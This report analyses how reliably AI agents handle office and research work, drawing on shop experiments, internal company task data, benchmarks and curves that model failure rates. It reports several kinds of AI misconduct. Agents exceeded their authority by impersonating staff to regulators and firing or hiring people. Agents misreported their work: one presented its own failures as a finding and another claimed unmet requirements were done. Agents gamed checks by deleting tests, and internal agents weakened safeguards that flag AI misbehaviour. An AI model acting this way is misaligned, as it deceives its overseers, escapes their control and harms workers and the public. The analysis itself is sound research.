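The agents remained easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract for the future delivery of onions, a type of contract that US law has banned since 1958, until an employee intervened. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, also offered someone a job as a security guard at less than the minimum wage. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing a similar machine talked it into giving away its entire stock.

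Andon Labs later opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, and people who do the physical work. The café's agent, which runs on Google's Gemini, handled much of the initial administration well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

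The café's agent did worse at routine ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and, according to Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Andon Labs suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of the context window, so the agent lost track of what it had bought. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports a similar problem at the San Francisco shop. When its agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had also lost track of the policy it wrote itself.

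These memory failures look fixable, since an ordinary stock system would have shown the agent how many gloves it had. A better database wouldn't have prevented a more serious failure, in which the café's agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café usually makes fewer than ten sales a day, and that on many days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. But profit is a poor measure of administrative skill, because a café with so few customers would probably lose money even if its orders and records were perfect.

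### What an agent could do unattended

Agents are closest to working unattended when they move data between systems, especially in short, independent jobs done through a programming interface. An 86% success rate on short screen tasks is too low without checks, but it may be enough if a program compares every record with its source and sends mismatches to a person. The same is true of sorting incoming mail, sending standard acknowledgements and proposing meeting times, where mistakes are usually easy to correct.

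A person needs to read the documents agents write, at least when they contain conclusions or go outside the company. Agents can write good drafts, but errors can build up when an agent edits the same document repeatedly. Copying new figures into a fixed template is safer because software can check the numbers.

Agents are further from handling transactions under company rules unattended. Mehta and colleagues' model solved 54.8% of tasks before training and 60.1% after it on τ²-Bench, which tests customer service for airlines, shops, telecoms companies and banks. The best models would probably do much better, and they also cause less accidental damage than they used to. In OpenAI's own test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the failure rate was 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate on ordinary tasks should be lower.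 But an agent can stay within its permissions and still refund the wrong amount, so companies have good reason to limit its spending and have a person approve large payments. In Anthropic's shop, Claudius could not buy anything without checking with a person.

There is little evidence on how well agents handle administrative tasks that take days, while other people respond and circumstances change. The benchmarks compress such work into one session and use simulated people. The shops ran for months, but each was a single business, and the published accounts don't give the error rate per order or the hours people spent correcting mistakes. An employer would need both figures, ideally from a trial in which agents and clerks handle the same month of invoices, appointments and letters, and somebody checks every record.

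## How do agents perform on tasks from real workplaces?

Agents do worse on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. In November 2026, none of six leading models met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The best score published by mid-2026 on commissioned freelance projects was about 16%. Both figures have risen fast but are still far below what an employer would expect from METR's time horizons, and only part of the gap has a clear explanation.

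### Epoch AI's own work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the organisation's general index of AI capability.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test of six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

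Epoch AI scored the results against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean the organisation could safely automate the task. The two highest scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it.

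Agents that score 65% may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean they did two thirds of the job. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and somebody who read only the write-up could have believed it. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

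Both models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

The finding that "none met the standard" partly reflects how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once agents can do them will always make agents look unready. The sample is also small, and a research organisation's work is not typical of office work. Even so, agents are clearly improving. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, written in February, researcher Anson Ho gave agents three real tasks that staff had done. The agents failed all three, and Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

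### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has far more data, because its researchers use agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) measures how often agents complete the tasks that staff give them. The subtitle refers to the agents' uneven abilities. Many of the tasks are ordinary software work, since OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

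EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had explained its method in a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier then judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably inflated the agents' success rate, because agents tend to do best where the result is clear. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison and applied the new version to both months, so the change of method doesn't explain the improvement.

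OpenAI warns that success rates may also reflect changes in the tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, success rates would rise even with the same model. They may also have become more ambitious, in which case success rates would understate the models' progress. The September report found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level work over the year. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that, in May 2026, more than 70% of Codex users had given the agent at least one task that would take a person over an hour, and that users had moved towards longer tasks as the agent improved.

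Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the inference and serving tasks as complex inference coding.

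Agents score far lower on inference code than on checking training runs, even though inference code can be tested, so they aren't always better at code than at other work. One possible reason is that inference code has to work with a large existing system and run fast as well as correctly. The two kinds of task may also differ in length, which would explain some of the gap. The 79% on training runs may overstate the agents' usefulness. If most runs are healthy, an agent can be right most of the time by reporting no problem, so its value depends on how many real faults it misses.

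Agents are much more useful to researchers who can step in. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. If that were still true in October, the 35% success rate without help would correspond to more than 70% with help. This estimate is rough because the two reports used different methods, but it suggests that many of the failed tasks only needed a correction or an answer to a question. Those tasks would still fail at a company that leaves agents to work alone overnight.

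OpenAI's researchers use agents increasingly heavily, which suggests they find them useful. In October, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, up 62% from September and from a little over $600 in mid-August. At the 90th percentile it was worth $23,000, more than double the September figure. Udinmwen's article describes researchers spending "up to" $23,000, but a tenth of them used more than that. OpenAI says some of the increase may come from more expensive models and from changes in how the agents work, so the fourfold rise in the median since August doesn't mean that researchers gave the agents four times as much work. The company's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

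The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports a survey of 101 people. Asked a hypothetical question, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers still complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

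None of these figures measures the harm an agent does when it goes wrong. A success rate counts all failures equally, whether the agent leaves a script unfinished or weakens a safeguard. EconoTimes also reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report from October, two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with Scale Labs. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index's 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The automation rate is the share of projects in which people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

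When the index first appeared, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but 15.8% is probably the better figure because it is exactly 38 of the 240 projects. The 95% confidence interval for that result is about 12% to 21%.

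The improvement is large, but it is partly due to the better harness that the Center for AI Safety gave the newer models. Several stronger models have come out since Fable 5 and would probably score higher.

The index is a fairly weak guide to how agents perform on software and office work. It covers web apps and data analysis, but also architecture, 3D design, animation and audio, where an agent has to judge how something looks or sounds. An agent could easily score low overall and much higher on the projects closest to office administration. The index is more useful as a reminder of how strict paying clients can be, since a client who orders a finished video has no use for one that meets only most of the brief.

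### How large is the gap with METR's trend?

Google has also begun to publish data on internal tasks, in the model card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam, an author and investor, used the Google and OpenAI data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. Faisal reports the resulting 80% horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as long for Google, or about six hours, and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or about nine hours.

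It is possible to check the OpenAI figure with METR's formula. Suppose that the tasks in the two bands take a person 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints if each doubling of time counts equally. Success rates of 46% and 35% have log odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so the slope β is 0.46. Solving for the two horizons, and doing the same for March, gives:

| Implied by OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
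|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure matches Naam's, although two points are weak evidence for a curve. The 80% horizon is the less certain of the two horizons because it is extrapolated down to 16 minutes from tasks that take at least two hours.

Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than the forecasts, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. By this report's rough calculation, the pace of progress depends on the success rate used. Between March and October, the 80% horizon barely moved, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is still very fast, though slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's new tasks.

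The six to nine hours are less reliable than the rest of Naam's comparison, because METR did not measure them. Naam inferred them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The first objection Naam lists from critics is that this index may be the wrong measure. It mixes abilities as different as mathematics and software engineering. In Lee's analysis, Astra had the highest overall score, 166 against 164 for Fable 5.1, because it scored a record 170 in mathematics, although it trailed in software engineering. A model that improves at mathematics would therefore appear to have a longer software time horizon.

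In another of Naam's comparisons, the index gives a particularly doubtful figure of 26.7 hours for the best 80% horizon on 1 September, which is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times Google's. With a slope of 0.46, an agent with that 80% horizon would have a 50% horizon of about 216 hours, or more than five working weeks, but METR's November update reportedly found about one week. The ratios are therefore mostly evidence against the extrapolation. Naam also finds that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, overstates the horizons by a factor of more than 100, which is a fair criticism of that forecast but not of METR's data.

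A fairer comparison uses METR's reported working week. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 80% horizon is between about 2.6 hours (for a slope of 0.35) and 8 hours (for a slope of 0.6). This is 10 to 30 times the OpenAI figure and 17 to 54 times the Google figure. So Naam is right that the gap is large, even without the capability index.

### What could explain the gap?

Another objection Naam lists is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to run an experiment it lacks the access rights to run. METR's tasks, by contrast, are meant to be solvable. If a share *q* of the company's tasks can't be done, an agent that succeeds at a proportion *p* of the rest has a measured success rate of (1 − *q*)*p*. This matters most for the 80% horizon. With 10% of tasks impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach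 80% overall, and with more than 20% impossible it can't reach 80%.

METR and OpenAI may also count human time differently. METR times people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a job that OpenAI counts as one hour might count as three at METR. The table applies both corrections to the October data, but their sizes are invented because nobody has published the real ones.

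| Assumption | 80% horizon at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| No correction | 16 minutes |
| 10% of tasks are impossible | 26 minutes |
| 20% of tasks are impossible | 44 minutes |
| 20% are impossible, and newcomers need three times as long | 2.2 hours |

The last figure is close to the bottom of METR's range. The two corrections together nearly close the gap, though both are fairly generous and neither is enough alone. The internal data therefore don't prove that METR's measurements are wrong.

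Missing context is probably the largest of the remaining causes. A colleague who asks for "the same analysis as last week" assumes that the agent knows which analysis, while METR's instructions don't depend on such knowledge. Researchers who plan to correct an agent as it works also have little reason to write a long prompt. This explanation fits the frequent interventions in OpenAI's September data. It also fits Astra's results in SWE-CoWork, the simulated software company, where its test score was higher when it had all the requirements from the start.

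A lack of context can't be the whole explanation, though. Epoch AI gave its agents about as much context as a new employee would get, and they still fell short. When Astra mistook its own token limit for a discovery, it already had the information it needed to notice the mistake, so better prompts would do little to prevent errors like that.

The effect of task choice is harder to assess, because it can raise or lower the success rate. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once at the peak of a typical day, according to The Rundown AI. Since another attempt takes so little of their time, they may try tasks they expect the agent to fail. A manager who has to pay for every attempt would be choosier and see a higher success rate with the same agent.

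Anthropic's public model Fable 5.1 tied with Astra on Epoch AI's tasks, and Mantell and Stewart report that it tied with Gemini 4 Argon on the capability index. These results don't support another suggestion critics have made to Naam, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself. This share of supervised work can't be compared with a success rate on unsupervised tasks.

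Naam credits METR with recognising that its tasks differ from messy real work, and METR's November update added judgment tasks for that reason. METR already expected time horizons to vary enormously between fields, so a 30-fold gap is consistent with its view. Faisal reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

The existing data rule out the most extreme ratios and show that missing context is not the only problem, but they can't separate the effect of better models from that of better delegation, or show how many of the failed tasks were possible. OpenAI or Google could take a random sample of the tasks its staff delegated in one month, record the context each request left out, and pay outside engineers to attempt them. Running old and new models on the same sample, with and without the added context, would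 then measure the effects of newer models and added context separately.

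## Why does reliability fall as tasks get longer?

The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, then its chance of success is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing 10 steps, but only about a 37% chance of completing 100.

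The formula assumes that mistakes are permanent, whereas real agents run tests, read error messages and repair some of what they get wrong. Repair makes an enormous difference over 100 steps, even if the agent still makes a mistake on 1% of them:

| Share of mistakes the agent repairs | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

The formula also treats failures as random and independent. Many failures recur on every attempt because the agent lacks a skill or misreads the instructions the same way each time. If one task in five contains a step that an agent can't do, retrying won't raise the agent's success rate above 80%.

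The evidence on whether agents can repair their mistakes is mostly discouraging. Wang and colleagues used Claude to trace each of 95 failed runs by teams of agents to its original mistake, which typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Going back to a checkpoint would have fixed only 35 of the runs, mainly because the fault was often in a plan that the agent would have followed again.

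The sample contains only failures, though, so it can't show how often agents repair a mistake and go on to succeed.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the agent's 50% horizon, *h*, is its half-life. Its chance of success on a task with human time *t* is

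*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. The fit suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

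The curves differ widely at high success rates. The table applies them to the invented agent from earlier, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and, on METR's curve, an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The last column uses a Weibull curve through the same two points. Statisticians use Weibull curves to study lifetimes because the curves allow the failure rate to rise or fall over time.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve |
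|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 27 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 44 seconds | 18 seconds |

Of the three curves, the one that assumes a constant failure rate predicts the highest success rate on short tasks and the lowest on long ones. It puts the agent's chance of completing a 40-hour task at 10%, compared with 31% on METR's curve.

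The choice of curve also affects how long an employer has to wait for a reliable agent. Going from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length takes about six doublings of the horizon under the constant rate and about ten under METR's curve. Ord estimated that the six doublings would take about four years, based on the seven-month doubling time METR had measured in early 2025.

### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

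All the 99% figures in the table are extrapolations from curves that researchers fit mostly to tasks with middling success rates. At a 99.9% success rate, METR's curve gives a horizon of 1.4 seconds, which is too short to be a task.

Measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, according to a note written for METR. METR's whole collection had 228 tasks in early 2026. The share of tasks with errors would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

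The existing data can't settle which curve is right. When Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull and logistic curves to METR's results for 14 models, each curve did better for seven of them. The two nearly coincide for success rates between 20% and 80% and separate at the extremes. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, notes that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long as the logistic one, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". (The gap in the table is smaller because both curves have to pass through the same 80% horizon.)

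Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on the method. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss criticised METR for ignoring differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. In the discussion of the article, METR's staff compared the results for one model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5. Its 80% horizon was 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty, 42 minutes by METR's method and 5 minutes for a random mix of easy and hard tasks. The random mix is closest to the work an employer would hand over as it comes in. METR's staff agreed that a horizon should measure something like it, although they couldn't explain why Moss's figure for it was so low.

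METR's 80% horizon of 42 minutes is also evidence against a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, a 50% horizon of about five hours would imply an 80% horizon of more than an hour and a half.

These problems have grown as the tasks have become too easy for the best models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones.

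### Do agents fail less often later in a task?

Hamilton's Weibull curves seemed to show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. A Weibull curve's shape parameter is below 1 when the failure rate falls over time. It was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people, suggesting that their failure rate falls even more steeply. In February 2026, these results persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant failure rate.

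The failure rate can fall as agents get further into their tasks even if no individual task gets safer. Suppose a single wrong step fails a task, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time in half of its tasks and 90% of the time in the other half. It fails 37% of the tasks within the first ten steps. It then fails 25% of the remaining tasks in the next ten steps, 17% of those still left in the ten after that, and 13% in the following ten. The rate falls only because the hard tasks tend to fail early, which leaves mostly easy ones.

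Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects METR's curve whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for the invented agent above. The curve would then look the same whether the failure rate within each task was falling, constant or rising. Ord may therefore have given up the constant rate too soon. The rate could still be constant within each task but differ between tasks, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote.

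Zhao also tested whether a step becomes harder when more steps follow it. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs (87%), but when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in 573 runs (72%). A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps. The per-step success rate *p* in the formula *p*ⁿ can therefore fall as *n* rises.

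Most of the drop for Qwen came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave Qwen the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. This supports using checkpoints in long jobs, as long as somebody has verified the saved result. The models were small and had no tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a coding agent.

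### Succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day also needs to know pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed.

Real pass^k results are quite different from pass@1 raised to the power *k*, which is what they would be if every attempt were independent and every task equally hard. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on customer-service tasks for a shop. The model succeeded in 61% of single attempts and had a 25% chance of succeeding eight times out of eight. By the formula, that chance would have been only 2%. The model must have handled some tasks correctly nearly every time and failed others repeatedly.

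*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when success rates vary between tasks, pass^k (the chance of succeeding at a task k times in a row) is higher than the average success rate multiplied by itself k times. The size of the gap indicates how far failures share a cause. Anthropic's figure of 42% for three successes in a row, at a success rate of 75%, is therefore the lowest value possible. The same variation makes retrying a failed task less helpful than the average success rate suggests.

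METR's data show the same thing on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on the same task had the same outcome far more often than chance would predict. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría used such runs to estimate the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. The usual horizon, for a single success, was on average about 2.3 times as long. For an agent with a usual horizon of 12 hours, the four-in-a-row horizon would therefore be about five hours. If the runs were independent, METR's curve for the invented agent would give about one hour.

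Consistent failures are easier to manage than random ones, but only if somebody can tell in advance which tasks will fail. Agents are not good at predicting their own failures. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* compares 15 agents on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of reliability. One measure is whether an agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The most accurate agent, which succeeded at 80% of tasks, scored 0.54. The best score was 0.75.

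Princeton's main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Accuracy in the table ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. This contrast is partly due to how the score works. Nearly all the agents already handle technical faults well, so that part of the score has little room to rise. The least accurate agent also scores high on consistency (0.80) because it nearly always fails.

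Other results are more worrying for office use. Some agents still do noticeably worse when somebody rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common breach of the safety rules. The newest models in the tracker predate the GPT-6 generation, so December's best agents may do better.

### Human time and the number of steps

Khanal and colleagues ran the largest direct test of how task length affects reliability. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person from less than five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs.

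Single-attempt success in the basic harness fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The partial scores, which give credit for each completed part of a task, show how much the decline depends on the kind of work:

| Type of work | Under 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
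| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The likely reason is that document tasks require fewer steps than software tasks that take a person the same time. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because an agent can read a whole file at once. A software task of that length needs 15 to 25. The time a task takes a person may therefore be a poor predictor of agent failure in routine document work.

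The steep decline in software also occurs mainly in weaker models. On software tasks longer than half an hour, the three strongest models succeeded in 75% to 82% of attempts, while Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 12%. The leading models of late 2026 are well ahead of all ten models, and their success rates would probably fall much less over two hours but similarly over longer tasks.

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than *p*ⁿ predicts because one error makes others more likely. Their data only weakly support this. Average success was slightly higher on the longest tasks (52%) than on those of 30 minutes to two hours (50.5%). If one error is enough to ruin a task, later errors don't matter, and for the same total number of errors, clustering would leave more runs error-free.

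A better explanation for part of the decline is that long tasks are harder from the start. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models, stopped before completing the first part in 2% of the shortest tasks and 11% of the longest.

The study also looked for breakdowns, in which an agent that has been working sensibly starts using its tools in a disorganised way. DeepSeek V3 broke down most often, in 19% of runs on the longest tasks, followed by MiniMax M2.5 at 13%. Khanal and colleagues think stronger models break down more often because they try more ambitious strategies.

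These figures are doubtful because of how the study detects breakdowns. It records one when an agent uses a wide variety of tools within five calls, in practice at least four. A competent agent might do that for good reasons, while the study would never flag an agent stuck repeating the same call. DeepSeek V3 still completed about 80% of the longest tasks.

The second harness had a notebook whose contents went into every prompt. It helped none of the ten models and made six worse on the longer tasks. This appears to contradict the usual advice to give agents a place to keep notes, but the runs were limited to 70 steps, so the agents probably had little need for notes, and writing them used up steps. Notes should matter more in a run that lasts for days and overflows the context window several times.

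### Losing one's place in a long list

Much office work is doing something simple to every line of a long list. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026), a September study from NVIDIA, tested this ability by itself. Models had to work through documents in one go, adding up numbers, sorting short lists of codes, looking up words or rearranging a table. The document and answer together ranged from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

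Accuracy fell by 62.8% on average between the shortest and longest documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of the seven models that completed the full test, got 91% of items right at the shortest length and 55% at the longest. It completed 41 of the 240 longest documents (17.1%) without an error, and the next best model completed 11.

The models usually performed the right operation but lost track of their position in the document. When sorting codes, they often produced a correctly sorted list that belonged to another line or matched nothing in the document. Removing the line numbers reduced accuracy by about 64% on sorting and 66% on looking up words in the longest documents. Accuracy also depended heavily on the operation. At the longest length, DeepSeek got 96% of the sums right but only 26% of the table entries.

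The test is harder than real office work because the models had to answer without tools and with their reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. A good agent would process the list with a short program, which wouldn't lose its place. Willette and colleagues also left out closed models, which often refused the task or stopped early in trial runs. The results are still useful for work that a simple program can't do, such as judging 1,000 letters of complaint, where they suggest numbering every item and processing the items in small batches.

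### Failures that nobody notices

Undetected failures become a larger problem as tasks get longer, even if the quality of checking stays the same. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and mistakenly accepts 10% of wrong ones. As the agent's success rate falls, wrong results make up more of what gets through:

| Agent's success rate | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
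| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 47% |

Rerunning the agent until a result passes doesn't solve this, because each new attempt can also produce a wrong result that passes. Long tasks are also usually harder to check, so the real increase could be steeper.

An agent's own report is a much weaker check than the one in this example. In the simulated software company, nearly a third of the requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as done failed their tests. In a long job, later steps then build on the unfinished work, and the damage from the failure grows.

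Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, calls this "silent failing" and suspects that it explains many stories of agents working alone for days. That is plausible where the only evidence is the user's own account. Gorman, who trains programmers, also concludes that nobody is likely to make this kind of technology work reliably on long runs. The large mathematical proofs are strong evidence against that conclusion, at least where a computer can check every step.

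Cheating is especially dangerous because it can stop a check from detecting failure. An agent that deletes a failing test, or writes the expected answer directly into the code, makes failed work look successful.

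## How reliable must an agent be before delegating to it pays?

How reliable an agent must be depends on what checking its work costs, how many failures the check catches and how much damage the missed ones do. The break-even success rate is the lowest at which delegating a task costs less than having a person do it. With plausible costs, it is 38% for two-day coding tasks and 98% for invoice entry. An agent that fails more than half of those coding tasks can therefore save a company money, while one that enters 97% of invoices correctly can lose it money.

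### The break-even formula

Suppose a person would do a task at a cost of *H*. Delegating it costs *A* for the agent and *V* for checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the check catches the failure with probability *d*, and somebody repairs the work at a cost of *R*. Otherwise the failure goes undetected and causes a loss of *L*. On average, delegation pays when

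*A* + *V* + (1 − *p*)(*dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*) < *H*

Solving for *p* gives the break-even success rate:

*p** = 1 − (*H* − *A* − *V*) / (*dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*)

Delegating to an agent breaks even when its failure rate is about equal to what the company saves from a success divided by the average cost of a failure. If a failure costs 20 times as much as a success saves, the agent can fail about once in 20 attempts, so the break-even success rate is about 95%.

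The two examples below use invented costs. The coding task takes a programmer 16 hours at $100 an hour. The invoice takes a clerk about ten minutes at $36 an hour, including overheads.

| | Two-day coding task | One invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Person does the task (*H*) | $1,600 | $6 |
| Agent (*A*) | $200 | $0.50 |
| Checking (*V*) | $300 | $1 |
| Repair (*R*) | $1,600 | $6 |
| Chance that the check catches a failure (*d*) | 95% | 50% |
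| Loss from an undetected failure (*L*) | $5,000 | $500 |
| Saving from a success | $1,100 | $4.50 |
| Average cost of a failure | $1,770 | $253 |
| Break-even success rate | 38% | 98.2% |

In the coding task, the company in effect pays $500 for a chance to avoid spending $1,600, and it usually notices when the attempt fails. Each failed invoice entry cancels the saving from 56 correct ones. OpenAI's agents, which completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, would not quite break even at the coding task's costs. An agent with an 86% success rate, which a leading model reaches on short screen tasks, would be far too unreliable for the invoices.

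The success rate in the formula has to be the share of results that the company can use. In its March 2026 study of agents' patches, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes based on automatic tests, but about 8 minutes based on the judgment of the projects' maintainers.

### Do real tasks need 95%?

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more, with self-driving cars as the classic example. This would help explain why people still wrote their own emails when the best models could supposedly do hour-long tasks. Its author was unsure what the right figure is in general and acknowledged that this weakened the argument.

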